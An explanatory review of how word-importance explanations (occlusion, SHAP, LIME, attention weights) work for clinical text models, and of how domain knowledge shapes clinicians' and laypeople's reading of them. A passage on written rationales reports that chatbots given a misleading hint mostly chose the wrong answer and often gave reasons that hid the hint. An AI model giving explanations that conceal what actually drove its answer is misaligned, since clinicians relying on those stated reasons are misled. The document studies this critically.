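# Domain Knowledge and the Understanding of Word-Importance Explanations in Medical and Legal Text Models

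## How word-importance explanations of clinical text are made and read

A word-importance explanation marks the words in a document that most influenced a machine-learning model's output. The technique behind it, feature attribution, scores each part of an input for its influence on one output. In text, the parts are usually words. Software then highlights the high-scoring words or passages in colour. For an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a mole, it colours regions instead, producing a heat map. Researchers have built word-importance displays for models that sort hospital notes, court cases and contracts, mostly so that the person who receives the model's output can check it.

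That check requires knowledge that the display does not contain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, with the example of a patient whom a model had classified as having flu. LIME marked "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. They argued that a doctor could then decide whether to trust the model, because people usually have prior knowledge of the field and can use it to accept or reject a prediction.

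Domain knowledge means knowledge of the field a document belongs to, such as medicine or law. It is separate from knowledge of machine learning, and many people who read a highlighted document have only one of the two, or neither. A layperson is someone without training in the document's field, so a cardiologist reading a contract is a layperson.

### What the model takes in and gives out

A clinical-text model uses notes written by health staff to predict something about a patient, such as death in hospital or a long stay. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, describe one called NYUTron, which they built for a New York hospital system. They collected 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients, hid words in them at random, and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to fill the gaps. They then trained it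 further on notes with known outcomes, separately for each of five tasks, including predicting death during the stay, return to hospital within 30 days and refusal of the insurance claim. In use, the program runs on a discharge note when the doctor signs it. No one enters definitions of medical terms or rules connecting them with outcomes, so any medical knowledge the network has comes from patterns of words.

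A newer approach skips the extra training. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose language model a cancer patient's discharge summary (the hospital's account of a finished stay) and asked whether the patient would die within 90 days. Their risk score was the rescaled probability that the model assigned to the answer meaning death. This score is not a reliable estimate of the patient's actual chance of dying. The model predicted death for 69% of patients on average with one wording of the question and 36% with another, but 16% died.

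Notes are also long, and Zhan and colleagues had to shorten between 37% and 66% of the summaries in each group of patients to fit a limit of 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, instead split long notes into overlapping chunks, which their network converted to lists of numbers and combined into one score for death within 30 days. When a note has been shortened, someone looking at the highlights may see a passage on the screen that the model never received. Mu and Chen also warn that networks can pick up templates, separators and stock phrases, which may be associated with an outcome only because of how one hospital writes its notes.

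### An invented note

The attribution methods are easiest to compare on a single case, here an invented one. A patient arrives with chest pain. The clinical note contains the phrase "no troponin rise", and a model uses the note to predict the patient's risk of dying in hospital. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the phrase as two parts, "no" and "troponin rise", and hold the rest of the note fixed. The model's output for each version of the phrase is as follows.

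| Version of the phrase (invented) | Model's risk |
|---|---|
| neither part | 0.30 |
| "troponin rise" alone | 0.60 |
| "no" alone | 0.30 |
| "no troponin rise", as in the note | 0.35 |

On its own, "no" has no effect, while "troponin rise" adds 0.30. Together they add only 0.05, because "no" cancels 0.25 of the 0.30. The methods differ mainly in where they assign this 0.25 reduction.

### Occlusion and SHAP

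Occlusion is the simplest method. It removes one part of the input and records how the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed this as a general way to study language networks. It erases a word, or a unit inside the network, to see whether this harms or helps the model's decision. In the invented note, deleting "troponin rise" from the full phrase lowers the risk from 0.35 to 0.30, so "troponin rise" scores +0.05. Deleting "no" raises the risk from 0.35 to 0.60, so "no" scores −0.25.

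These two scores sum to −0.20, which corresponds to nothing in the table. Each occlusion score measures the effect of removing one feature on its own, so the scores are not shares of a total. This is easy to miss when they appear as percentages. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) applied occlusion to a cancer-risk calculator, where removing a feature means resetting it to a baseline value, such as an age of 40 or no smoking. For one fictitious patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, difficulty swallowing scored 30.8% and age 28.7%, so these two scores alone add up to nearly twice the predicted risk.

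Occlusion tests a part only in the company of all the other parts. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, tests it in every possible company. The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Start from the base value, which is the output to expect when none of the parts is known. Add the parts one at a time and note how much the output moves as each arrives. Do this for every order of arrival, then average. As a formula, the score of part *i* is

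$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all parts, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output when only the parts in *S* are present. The upright bars count the members of a group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group *S* arrives before *i*. With two parts there are two orders, so each fraction is one half:

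- "troponin rise": ½ × (0.60 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.35 − 0.30) = +0.175
- "no": ½ × (0.30 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.35 − 0.60) = −0.125

This time the scores sum to +0.05, exactly the difference between the base value of 0.30 and the actual output of 0.35. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two further properties: a feature absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution increases or stays the same.

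SHAP splits the disputed 0.25 equally between "troponin rise" (0.30 − 0.125) and "no" (0 − 0.125), whereas occlusion assigns the full amount to each. Both calculations are correct, but the effect belongs to the two parts jointly, and a method that gives one number per word cannot represent a joint effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reviews methods that score pairs of words or passages for this reason. The ordinary highlight, with one colour per word, is still the most common form.

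SHAP values for a real clinical note are estimates. The number of word groups doubles with every added word, so software samples only some of them. Most models also cannot run on an input with arbitrary gaps, so Lundberg and Lee define the output for an input with gaps as an average over the words that could fill them.

### LIME

LIME also works by deletion, but it deletes many words at once and sorts out the credit afterwards. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the procedure:

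1. List the distinct words of the document.
2. Draw at random how many of them to delete, then which ones, and make a copy of the document without them. Repeat this, by default until there are 5,000 copies.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, larger for copies that keep more of the original words.
5. Find the simple weighted sum, with one coefficient per word, that comes closest to the model's outputs on the copies, taking the weights into account.

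The coefficients are the scores, and the display usually shows only the largest.

In step 2, LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word together, so a medical note with "no fever", "no cough" and "no troponin rise" gets a single score for all three instances of "no". *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, a normal chest report that twice used "no" to rule out disease. LIME ranked "no" as the largest contributor to the model's output of "no abnormality". A radiologist may find that reasonable, since reports on healthy chests mostly list diseases the patient does not have. Other readers see strong highlighting on a common word that carries little information by itself. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) found that LIME often picks out words like "and" in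 discharge summaries.

Step 4 depends on a setting called the bandwidth, which fixes how steeply the weights fall as more words disappear. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples the score of the word "came" went from negative to positive as they widened it. The bandwidth can also change the scores for the invented note. Suppose LIME had only the four versions in the table. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives "troponin rise" +0.175 and "no" −0.125, the same as SHAP. If the version with both parts missing counts for almost nothing, the sum can match the other three exactly, and the scores become +0.05 and −0.25, the same as occlusion. LIME's default bandwidth is much closer to the second case, since it gives a copy with half the words gone a weight of about 0.5 and a copy with all of them gone about 0.0003. The resemblance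 to SHAP in the first case is expected, because Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights makes a LIME-style fit return the Shapley values.

### Attention weights

Occlusion, SHAP and LIME change a model's input and measure how its output changes, without looking inside the model. Attention weights, by contrast, are an internal part of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They set how much the model uses one word when processing another.

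For every word the network computes three lists of numbers, known as the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the results into positive shares that sum to one, and uses those shares to average the values. The share that goes to position *t* is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* is the query, *k* a key and *d* the length of those lists. In a common type of classifier the query that counts belongs to a special marker, whose final state feeds the prediction. A transformer does all this many times over, in parallel units called heads and in successive layers, so somebody has to merge many sets of weights into one score per word. As Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out, taking the average over the heads and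 taking the maximum can give very different highlights.

They identify two deeper limits of attention weights. The weights are never negative, so they cannot show direction. In the invented note, "no" and "troponin rise" would both have positive weights, and the colour would not show which part raises the risk and which lowers it. The size of those weights cannot be worked out from the four risks. Attention weights also take no account of later steps in the network. If the network then multiplies a word's value by zero, the word has no influence, but its attention weight stays as high as before.

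Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace took a hostile film review in which the word "waste" drew the most attention and constructed a different set of weights that centred on "was". The model's output stayed the same. They argued that both words cannot be responsible, so highlighting either as the reason is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights and frozen the rest, which may produce a combination that training would never reach. This is a fair objection to the experiment, but it is less useful to a person who sees a highlighted word and wants to know what it did to the output. An attention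 weight does not show even whether the word counted for or against the prediction.

### What a reader needs to know

Suppose SHAP has coloured the invented note, with "troponin rise" in red for +0.175 and "no" in blue for −0.125. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, so a rise is a warning sign. A doctor knows this and can tell that red is right for "troponin rise" and blue is right for "no", since the absence of a rise is good news. The doctor may also question why the two scores add up to +0.05, which means the model puts this patient at slightly higher risk than one whose note does not mention troponin. The model may handle denials badly, or the higher score may be sound, because staff measure troponin when they suspect a heart problem, and such patients may be sicker than others.

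A reader who doesn't know the word "troponin" can't judge whether its colour in the display makes sense. They might assume that troponin is a drug and that its failure to rise is bad news. If the colours were swapped, the display would seem just as reasonable to them.

Readers rarely need specialist knowledge to judge word-importance explanations of text on everyday subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism and got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. Anyone who reads English can see that something is wrong there, but it takes medical knowledge to judge whether "troponin" should affect a prediction of a patient's death.

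To judge a highlight, a reader needs to know what the term means, how it usually relates to the outcome, what the score measures, and which expected findings are absent.

With domain knowledge, a reader knows what a word means and how it usually relates to the predicted outcome. A glossary can replace only some of this knowledge. A reader could learn from one that troponin is "a protein found in heart muscle" and still not know whether a rise is good or bad.

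Domain knowledge also helps a reader notice when something expected is missing from a note. The display cannot help with this, because it can only highlight words that are there. (One of SHAP's defining properties is that anything absent scores zero.) A doctor assessing chest pain, for example, will look for the result of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but if the note contains none, no highlight will draw attention to the gap. When an expected finding is not highlighted, however, a doctor cannot tell why from medical knowledge alone. Staff may not have recorded it, the software may have cut off that part of the note, or the model may have received the finding and produced much the same output as it would have without it.

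Domain knowledge does not help a reader understand what the score measures. A cardiologist is no more likely than anyone else to know that +0.175 is an average over orders of arrival while +0.05 is the effect of one deletion, or that a change of method would move the strongest colour from "troponin rise" to "no". Both numbers describe how the model's output changes when words in a note change, not how much a troponin rise adds to the patient's risk of dying. Mu and Chen make the related complaint that word scores show where in the text the influence lies but not what concept the network has formed from it. A computer scientist may know all of this and still know no more about troponin than a layperson does.

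### Faithfulness and plausibility

When a doctor finds the red on "troponin rise" sensible, the explanation is plausible to that doctor but may not be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes these two qualities, which people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine or law depends on how well it matches what experts regard as good reasons. Researchers often measure plausibility, which some call alignment, by comparing a highlight with the passages that human annotators marked. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct, and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

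Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The doctor's approval therefore shows only that the explanation is plausible. The "Posting" highlight was implausible but valuable because it was roughly faithful.

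Researchers test faithfulness by altering the text instead. Sun describes two usual tests: comprehensiveness, which deletes the highlighted words and checks that the model's confidence drops, and sufficiency, which keeps only those words and checks that the prediction stays the same. Both can mislead because a note with words removed is unlike anything in the model's training data. In another approach, one network selects a passage, called a rationale, and a second network makes the prediction from that passage alone. The rationale then serves as the explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues favour this design for medicine because it guarantees that the prediction is based on the passage shown. It does not show why the passage led to that prediction, so readers need domain knowledge as much as before.

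An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights never reflected what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with convincing reasons that are not the model's.

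### Disregard and misuse

Explanations can fail their readers in two main ways. One is disregard, which means leaving an explanation unused, whether or not it carries useful information. Someone who does not know what troponin is may skip the coloured phrase and look only at the 0.35. A doctor who does know may do the same because they are short of time or because "no" in strong blue looks silly to them. Disregard is not always a mistake, since readers are right to ignore an unfaithful highlight.

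Misuse means drawing a conclusion that the explanation does not support. A reader might take troponin's score of +0.175 as a measure of how much troponin endangers the patient, or treat a sensible-looking highlight as evidence that the prediction is correct. The most dangerous form of misuse is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A reader can also misuse an explanation by rejecting a sound prediction because the highlighted words seem odd.

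Missing domain knowledge can lead to either failure. A layperson who cannot interpret "troponin rise" may ignore it, or may take a technical term in bright red as a sign that the model has found something serious. Expertise helps only partly, because a doctor who recognises the term still does not know what the score measures, and has little reason to look further when a familiar term appears in the expected colour. To tell over-reliance from ordinary agreement, a researcher has to know the right answer in each case and include cases the model gets wrong, because following a model whose predictions are all correct does not show over-reliance.

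## Hospital notes: what gets highlighted and what nurses and doctors make of it

Highlights on real hospital notes are messier than those on the invented phrase "no troponin rise". Miok and colleagues collected 467 discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American hospital records. They cut each summary to 1,024 tokens and trained ModernBERT, a transformer, to classify each patient's stay as long or short relative to the group's median. They used LIME to explain the model's outputs.

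A discharge summary describes a completed hospital stay, so a highlighted procedure may have happened halfway through it. A doctor knows this and would read a highlight on "cystoscopy" (an inspection of the bladder with a thin camera) as part of what happened during the stay. A layperson who hears that the model "predicts" length of stay could mistake the same word for an early warning sign.

### The words LIME picks out

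In each of 20 summaries, Miok and colleagues deleted the ten words with the highest LIME scores one at a time, highest first, and recorded the model's confidence after each deletion. Confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two deletions and barely changed after the third or fourth. When they deleted random words instead, confidence declined gradually.

The sharp drop supports LIME, because it means the top-ranked words did influence the output. The flat stretch is harder to interpret because the deletions were cumulative. The seventh word was removed only after the six ranked above it, and it might have mattered more in the intact note. Still, someone who sees ten coloured words will probably assume that all ten matter. Medical knowledge could make this worse. Suppose "and" ranks first and "ureteral" eighth. A doctor would focus on "ureteral", because it makes sense in a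 kidney-stone case, although deleting it changes the output very little.

In a second demonstration, they pooled the top ten words from each of 20 summaries and counted which came up most often. The list included "no", "and" and "Your", along with numbers and underscores. After they removed symbols, numbers and function words (such as "and" or "the"), the list contained "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", and looked much more medical.

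Some of the odd highlights have ordinary causes, but recognising them takes familiarity with the records more than knowledge of the human body. In MIMIC-IV, underscores replace names and dates that have been removed, and a capitalised "Your" probably comes from the patient instructions at the end of many summaries. The highlighted "no" is more troublesome, because its single score covers every denial in the note. Both laypeople and doctors may conclude that the software is broken and stop looking at the highlights, and medical expertise does little to prevent this.

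The count probably overstates the problem a little. "And" occurs in almost every summary and can appear in all 20 lists, while "cystoscopy" can appear only in the lists of patients whose notes mention one. Miok and colleagues attribute the high scores of such words to their frequency or position in the text, but they do not report how removing only "and" changes the output. Hiding the function words would not solve the problem, because, as they warn, filtering can discard expressions that have meaning only in context. If "no" were filtered out, for example, a display of "no fever" would colour only "fever", which a hurried reader could take as a finding.

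Function words also rank high in explanations outside medicine. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that sort scanned and digital documents, kept only the top 1% of words by attribution score and still found that function words dominated in all classes. It suggests this is largely because they are so frequent in the data, though some may carry real structural cues. In one class, "Company", "Financial", "December" and "31." all ranked high, and the paper treats the last two as having no direct relevance. A reader who knows accounting might disagree, since many companies close their books on 31 December.

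### When "and" carries medical information

In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied medical coding, the translation of hospital notes into standard codes for billing and records. Their model has a separate set of attention weights for each code, and for the code meaning an infected surgical wound, these weights highlighted "and". The highlight may be meaningful even though it looks absurd, because a transformer mixes information from the surrounding words into each word as it processes a text. By the last layer, the numbers stored at the position of "and" may contain a good deal of information about the wound mentioned next to it.

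To check this, they trained a second, small network to rebuild those stored numbers from a kind of dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i h_i$$

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers for one word, each *h* is a dictionary entry of the same length, and each *f* is how strongly that entry is present. Training penalises the total of the strengths, so most are zero and each word uses only a few entries. To list the codes each entry affects, Wu and colleagues subtracted entries from a word one at a time and recorded which codes became less probable. In the wound example, "and" contained an entry connected with wounds that fail to heal.

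They repeated the exercise for function words with strong attention weights in 8,000 notes. For 91% of these words, the code that had drawn attention to the word was among the top ten codes linked to the trained dictionary's entries most active in that word. With a dictionary of random entries, the figure was 37%, so the right code turns up fairly often by chance.

This is more a defence of the model than a help to people reading the highlights. A coloured "and" looks the same whether it holds information about a wound or nothing, and a surgeon can't see those stored numbers any better than a layperson can. The dictionary entries are not easy to interpret either. Wu and colleagues showed a doctor and a medical trainee sets of five words in context, four of which strongly activated one entry, and asked them to find the odd one out. They found it 49% of the time with one version of the dictionary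 and 56% with another. Guessing would give 20%, but the random dictionary reached 44%.

The result also does not carry over directly to the kidney-stone notes. Attention weights apply to a position inside the network, which already holds information from neighbouring words. LIME deletes the word from the text before the network processes it. If "and" has a high LIME score, either deleting "and" changes the output or LIME's fit is poor, and what the network would have stored at that position does not show which.

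### A broken note with a high score

For their third demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a short, medically coherent note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and signs of heart damage. LIME made 500 versions of it by removing random words, and 86 of these (17.2%) scored above 0.75 for a long stay. One version, which scored 0.778, reads in part: "with type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain. Vitals. Labs: CK-."

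The table lists the damaged phrases next to the originals. Miok and colleagues did not show them to anyone, so the last two columns are conjecture about how people might read them.

| Intact note | 0.778 version | A reader without medical training | A doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "type 2 diabetes" | "type diabetes" | A typing slip | The type is missing, though type 2 is likely at 65 |
| "chronic kidney disease" | "chronic disease" | A complete phrase, with nothing obviously missing | A gap, because the organ matters |
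| "chest pain and dyspnea" | "pain" | Pain of any kind | The site is missing, and so is the shortness of breath |
| "Vitals stable" | "Vitals" | A heading | No way to know whether pulse and blood pressure were normal |
| "elevated troponin and CK-MB" | "CK-" | Perhaps a negative test result, with the hyphen as a minus sign | The stump of CK-MB, an enzyme that damaged heart muscle releases |
| "admit for observation and IV nitroglycerin" | ": for nitroglycerin" | Perhaps puzzling, as the name of an explosive | A drug for heart pain, so probably a heart case |

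Anyone can see that something is missing from "type diabetes", but "chronic disease" is grammatical, so only a reader who expects the name of an organ will notice that it is missing. The most misleading fragment is "CK-", which a layperson could take to mean that a sign of heart damage is absent when it is present. A doctor might guess the gist of the original from "CK-" and "nitroglycerin". Miok and colleagues describe this version as lacking medical interpretability, which is true for a layperson but only partly true for a cardiologist.

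LIME users see only the original note, with colours that depend on how the model scored hundreds of altered versions like these. The 0.778 version keeps 17 of the note's 36 distinct words, as LIME counts them. At LIME's default bandwidth it would have a weight of about 0.46, compared with 1 for the intact note, so broken text like this meaningfully affects the final scores. A doctor judging whether a highlight on "troponin" is sensible has a patient in mind, but the score behind the highlight comes largely from notes that no hospital would write.

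It is less clear how bad the 86 high scores are, because Miok and colleagues do not give the intact note's score. A version that kept half the words and scored 0.778 would be unremarkable if the intact note scored 0.80, but alarming if it scored 0.50, because deleting words at random would then have made a long stay look more likely. The note also describes a heart patient, while the model was trained on patients with kidney stones, so even the intact text was unusual for it. Miok and colleagues also list instability among LIME's faults, meaning that repeated runs can give different highlights, but they infer this from the random deletions and did not compare repeated runs.

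They expect similar trouble with legal texts, where fragments have indeed been a problem for lawyers. But their demonstrations cover only the output of software, and finding out what health staff make of that output requires asking the staff.

### Four explanations of a predicted death

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 practising clinicians, 78% of them nurses. The model in question reads the note written on a patient's admission to intensive care and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Each clinician compared four ways of explaining its output:

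- LIME scores for individual words
- highlighted passages chosen by attention weights
- earlier patients with similar notes
- a written rationale from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model

Of the 32 clinicians, 15 ranked the written rationale first, 12 ranked LIME first, and the other five chose one of the two remaining formats. Twenty-one found the attention highlights of low relevance.

Calling a highlighted passage "low relevance" is a medical judgement, because a nurse has to know which findings at admission bear on survival and see that the passage contains none of them, or only minor ones. A layperson with the same display could say that the colours were distracting or the passage too long, but not that it was irrelevant to survival. Here, domain knowledge gave people grounds to reject an explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped.

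Each of the other formats requires medical knowledge in a different way. With LIME, the reader has to work out how a word relates to death. An intensive-care nurse does this easily for a word like "intubated" (on a breathing tube), which may be why so many ranked LIME first. With similar patients, the reader has to judge which similarities matter. Two notes can share most of their wording while one patient is 40 and the other 85, and someone who doesn't know how much age matters for the illness can't tell whether the comparison is fair.

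A written rationale requires the least domain knowledge to understand, because it names a finding and explains why it is dangerous, while a highlight leaves the reader to make that connection. This makes the format convenient for experts but risky for everyone else. A layperson can follow "raised lactate suggests that the organs are short of oxygen" without being able to tell whether it is right or whether it applies to this patient.

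Hou and Wang screened out obviously wrong explanations before the clinicians saw any. This is reasonable for comparing formats at their best, but it means the survey measured clinicians' opinions and not whether they would notice bad highlights or be misled by them. The LIME displays that 12 clinicians preferred may also have been tidier than those the method usually produces, if the kidney-stone notes are any guide. Roughly three quarters of the group were nurses, so the ranking reflects nurses' preferences more than doctors'.

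### Where the written rationale came from

Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 the patient's note and the label that another model had predicted, and asked it to justify the label. GPT-4 had no access to the predicting model's scores or internal numbers, so it could only explain why someone reading the note might expect this outcome. That explanation may be medically excellent and still have nothing in common with what the predicting model responded to, which could have been a template phrase or an "and". When 15 clinicians rank the rationale first, they show that it was plausible, but they don't test whether it was faithful to the predicting model.

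Supplying the label also creates a risk that the explanation will justify a wrong prediction. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar effect by giving 100 medical exam questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in one condition with a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints, but chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases when the hint named it. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, and gave other reasons for the wrong answer. A predicted label works much like such a hint. If the mortality model wrongly predicts survival and GPT-4 is given that label, it will probably write a competent paragraph about why the patient should survive.

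Even when a language model explains its own answer, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. In another test, Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the parts of the question that its reasoning relied on, blanked out one quoted part at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues treat this as likely evidence, but not proof, that the explanations were unfaithful. Their caution is justified because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can give the same answer after losing a clue that contributed to it.

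In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026), letting a language model experiment on the classifier first did not make its rationales as faithful as SHAP's. The researchers used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to explain a classifier that judged whether medical studies were methodologically rigorous. GPT-4o could blank out words in a study's text and see how the classifier's output changed, first for each token separately and then for combinations it chose, over ten rounds. It then scored each token. To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed tokens in order of their scores and averaged the resulting change in the classifier's probability, counting a change in the expected direction as positive. On 200 studies, SHAP scored 0.222 by this measure, and GPT-4o scored 0.025 or 0.029, depending on the instructions.

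Readers need domain knowledge to spot one of the model's mistakes. GPT-4o scored "pilot" as a sign of rigour, while SHAP and the written criteria for rigour both counted it against a study. A researcher would know that a pilot study in medicine is a small preliminary trial and would notice the error at once, but most other people would learn little from seeing "pilot" highlighted in either colour.

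Zhou and colleagues tried only two sets of instructions on a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better at this kind of task. A more capable model would not fix the setup in Hou and Wang's survey, though, because the only classifier result GPT-4 had was the label.

Studies often rate written rationales on cases that favour the model. In *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, a psychiatrist and psychiatry residents gave a language model's rationales for its predictions of whether patients would recover 4.3 out of 5 for correctness. They rated only cases the model had predicted correctly, 256 in all. The raters also disagreed about how consistent the rationales were, with averages ranging from 3.4 to 4.9.

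Afolabi and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether laypeople would judge such texts differently. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to 30 medical questions that members of the public had posted online. The doctors separated the models clearly and put ChatGPT first, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors considered them more accurate and complete. This fits the idea that people without medical knowledge judge an explanation by how it reads, but the two groups answered different questions. Doctors scored things like accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. With only ten laypeople, mostly in their twenties, this is weak evidence at best. Experiments on skin diagnosis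 test more directly how far persuasive text misleads people when the AI is wrong.

### Single words and whole sentences

A second survey of clinicians also found that they liked written explanations, and its design helps to separate the possible reasons. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates from an interview whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. The interview follows a fixed order of questions about 15 groups of symptoms. Software splits the transcript by symptom group, a language model condenses each part into a third-person summary, and a classifier labels each summary as high-risk or healthy. The system gives the person whichever label the majority of summaries received. SHAP then scores how much each word contributed to the classification.

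The researchers showed the SHAP results in seven formats to 28 clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, who rated each format's interpretability from 1 to 5.

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom groups | 3.71 |
| One narrative summary | 4.08 |
| Several narrative summaries | 4.21 |
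| Highest-scoring sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

All these formats use the same kind of word score but show different units of text. The highest-scoring sentence is the one whose words have the highest average SHAP score, and it is printed under the name of its symptom. One example, under "Ideas of Guilt", reports that the person constantly dwells on past problems. This format did as well as the narratives, which another language model wrote from such sentences and their surroundings, and the statistical tests found no difference among the top four formats. A complete sentence under a clinical heading may therefore be enough to explain why the clinicians preferred text to highlights, without assuming a taste for fluent prose.

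This also suggests why LIME did so much better among Hou and Wang's clinicians than word-level displays did here. In an intensive-care note, a single word can name a serious condition. People in a psychiatric interview describe their lives in everyday words, and "problem" or "feel" could relate to almost any symptom or to none. No study has tested this comparison directly, and the two surveys also differ in other ways, including the attribution method and the participants' professions.

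The narratives in Fong's system are probably more faithful than GPT-4's rationales about dying patients, because the classifier's SHAP scores determine which passages they describe. However, a different model writes the narratives, and an automatic check found that 6.76% of their statements contradicted their source. That is a high rate for a clinician deciding about treatment, particularly because a false statement in fluent clinical prose is harder to notice than a highlighted "and".

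Fong and colleagues made their hopes for the system clear to the experts. In the questionnaire, they said it was more than 90% accurate, called this very exciting, and invited the experts to join the paper as clinical advisers. The favoured formats were also the ones the team had developed with clinicians. The gap between 2.5 and 4.2 is probably too large to be explained by politeness alone, but the exact figures call for some caution. As in the intensive-care survey, the experts did not have to find a mistake.

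One expert could not tell whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary of the case. The classifier works on the summaries, so the highlights can miss anything that the first language model dropped, and psychiatric training does not help experts discover this.

### Research abstracts: the probability beats the highlight

All the surveys so far asked people to judge explanations without using them in a task. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had medical experts work with them. Five experts from different specialties each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trials or systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. They worked on Epistemonikos, a platform that doctors use to find medical evidence. They read abstracts rather than hospital notes, but the task was one that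 people with medical training might do anyway.

For each article, the experts saw the type a transformer had predicted and the probability of that prediction. Depending on the condition, they also saw attention weights in the abstract, shown as background colour, as darker or lighter letters, or as a bar beneath each word. The weights were averaged over the heads of the network's last layer. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the probability and the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5.

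The experts' ratings of the probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. Average ratings of the highlights peaked at about 3 and were mostly well below that. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75; for randomised trials, darker and lighter letters averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62. Bars were rated lowest for every type of article, although design theory favours them because people compare lengths more accurately than shades. These experts evidently did not want to read off the exact weight of a word.

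Lack of domain knowledge cannot explain the low ratings, since the experts knew the terms and the categories. Their knowledge may even have made the highlights unnecessary, because many abstracts name their own study design and someone who has read hundreds of them can find "randomised" without highlighting. The highlights could also have been poor, partly because attention weights do not show whether a word counted for or against the predicted type.

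The probability's success needs the same scrutiny. On a large test set the model scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed articles with false assignments, so agreeing with its predictions was nearly always sensible. A probability from a poor model would look just as precise. The scores that Zhan and colleagues obtained for cancer patients rose and fell with the wording of the question. Unlike a highlight, a probability shows only how strongly the model favours its answer and doesn't explain the grounds for it.

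Carvallo and colleagues also asked the experts to rate their workload, on scales where higher numbers mean more of the quality being rated. Mental demand was lowest with background colour, at 37.2 compared with 46.1 for plain text. But the experts rated their own performance highest with plain text, and also found it least frustrating, with a frustration score of 27.8 compared with 49.4 for bars. Carvallo and colleagues suspect that familiarity played a part, because the platform normally shows plain text. With five participants and wide variation between ratings, small differences mean little. The performance scores are also self-ratings, and they do not report whether the experts sorted more articles correctly with highlights than without, or what the experts did with the few articles that the model got wrong.

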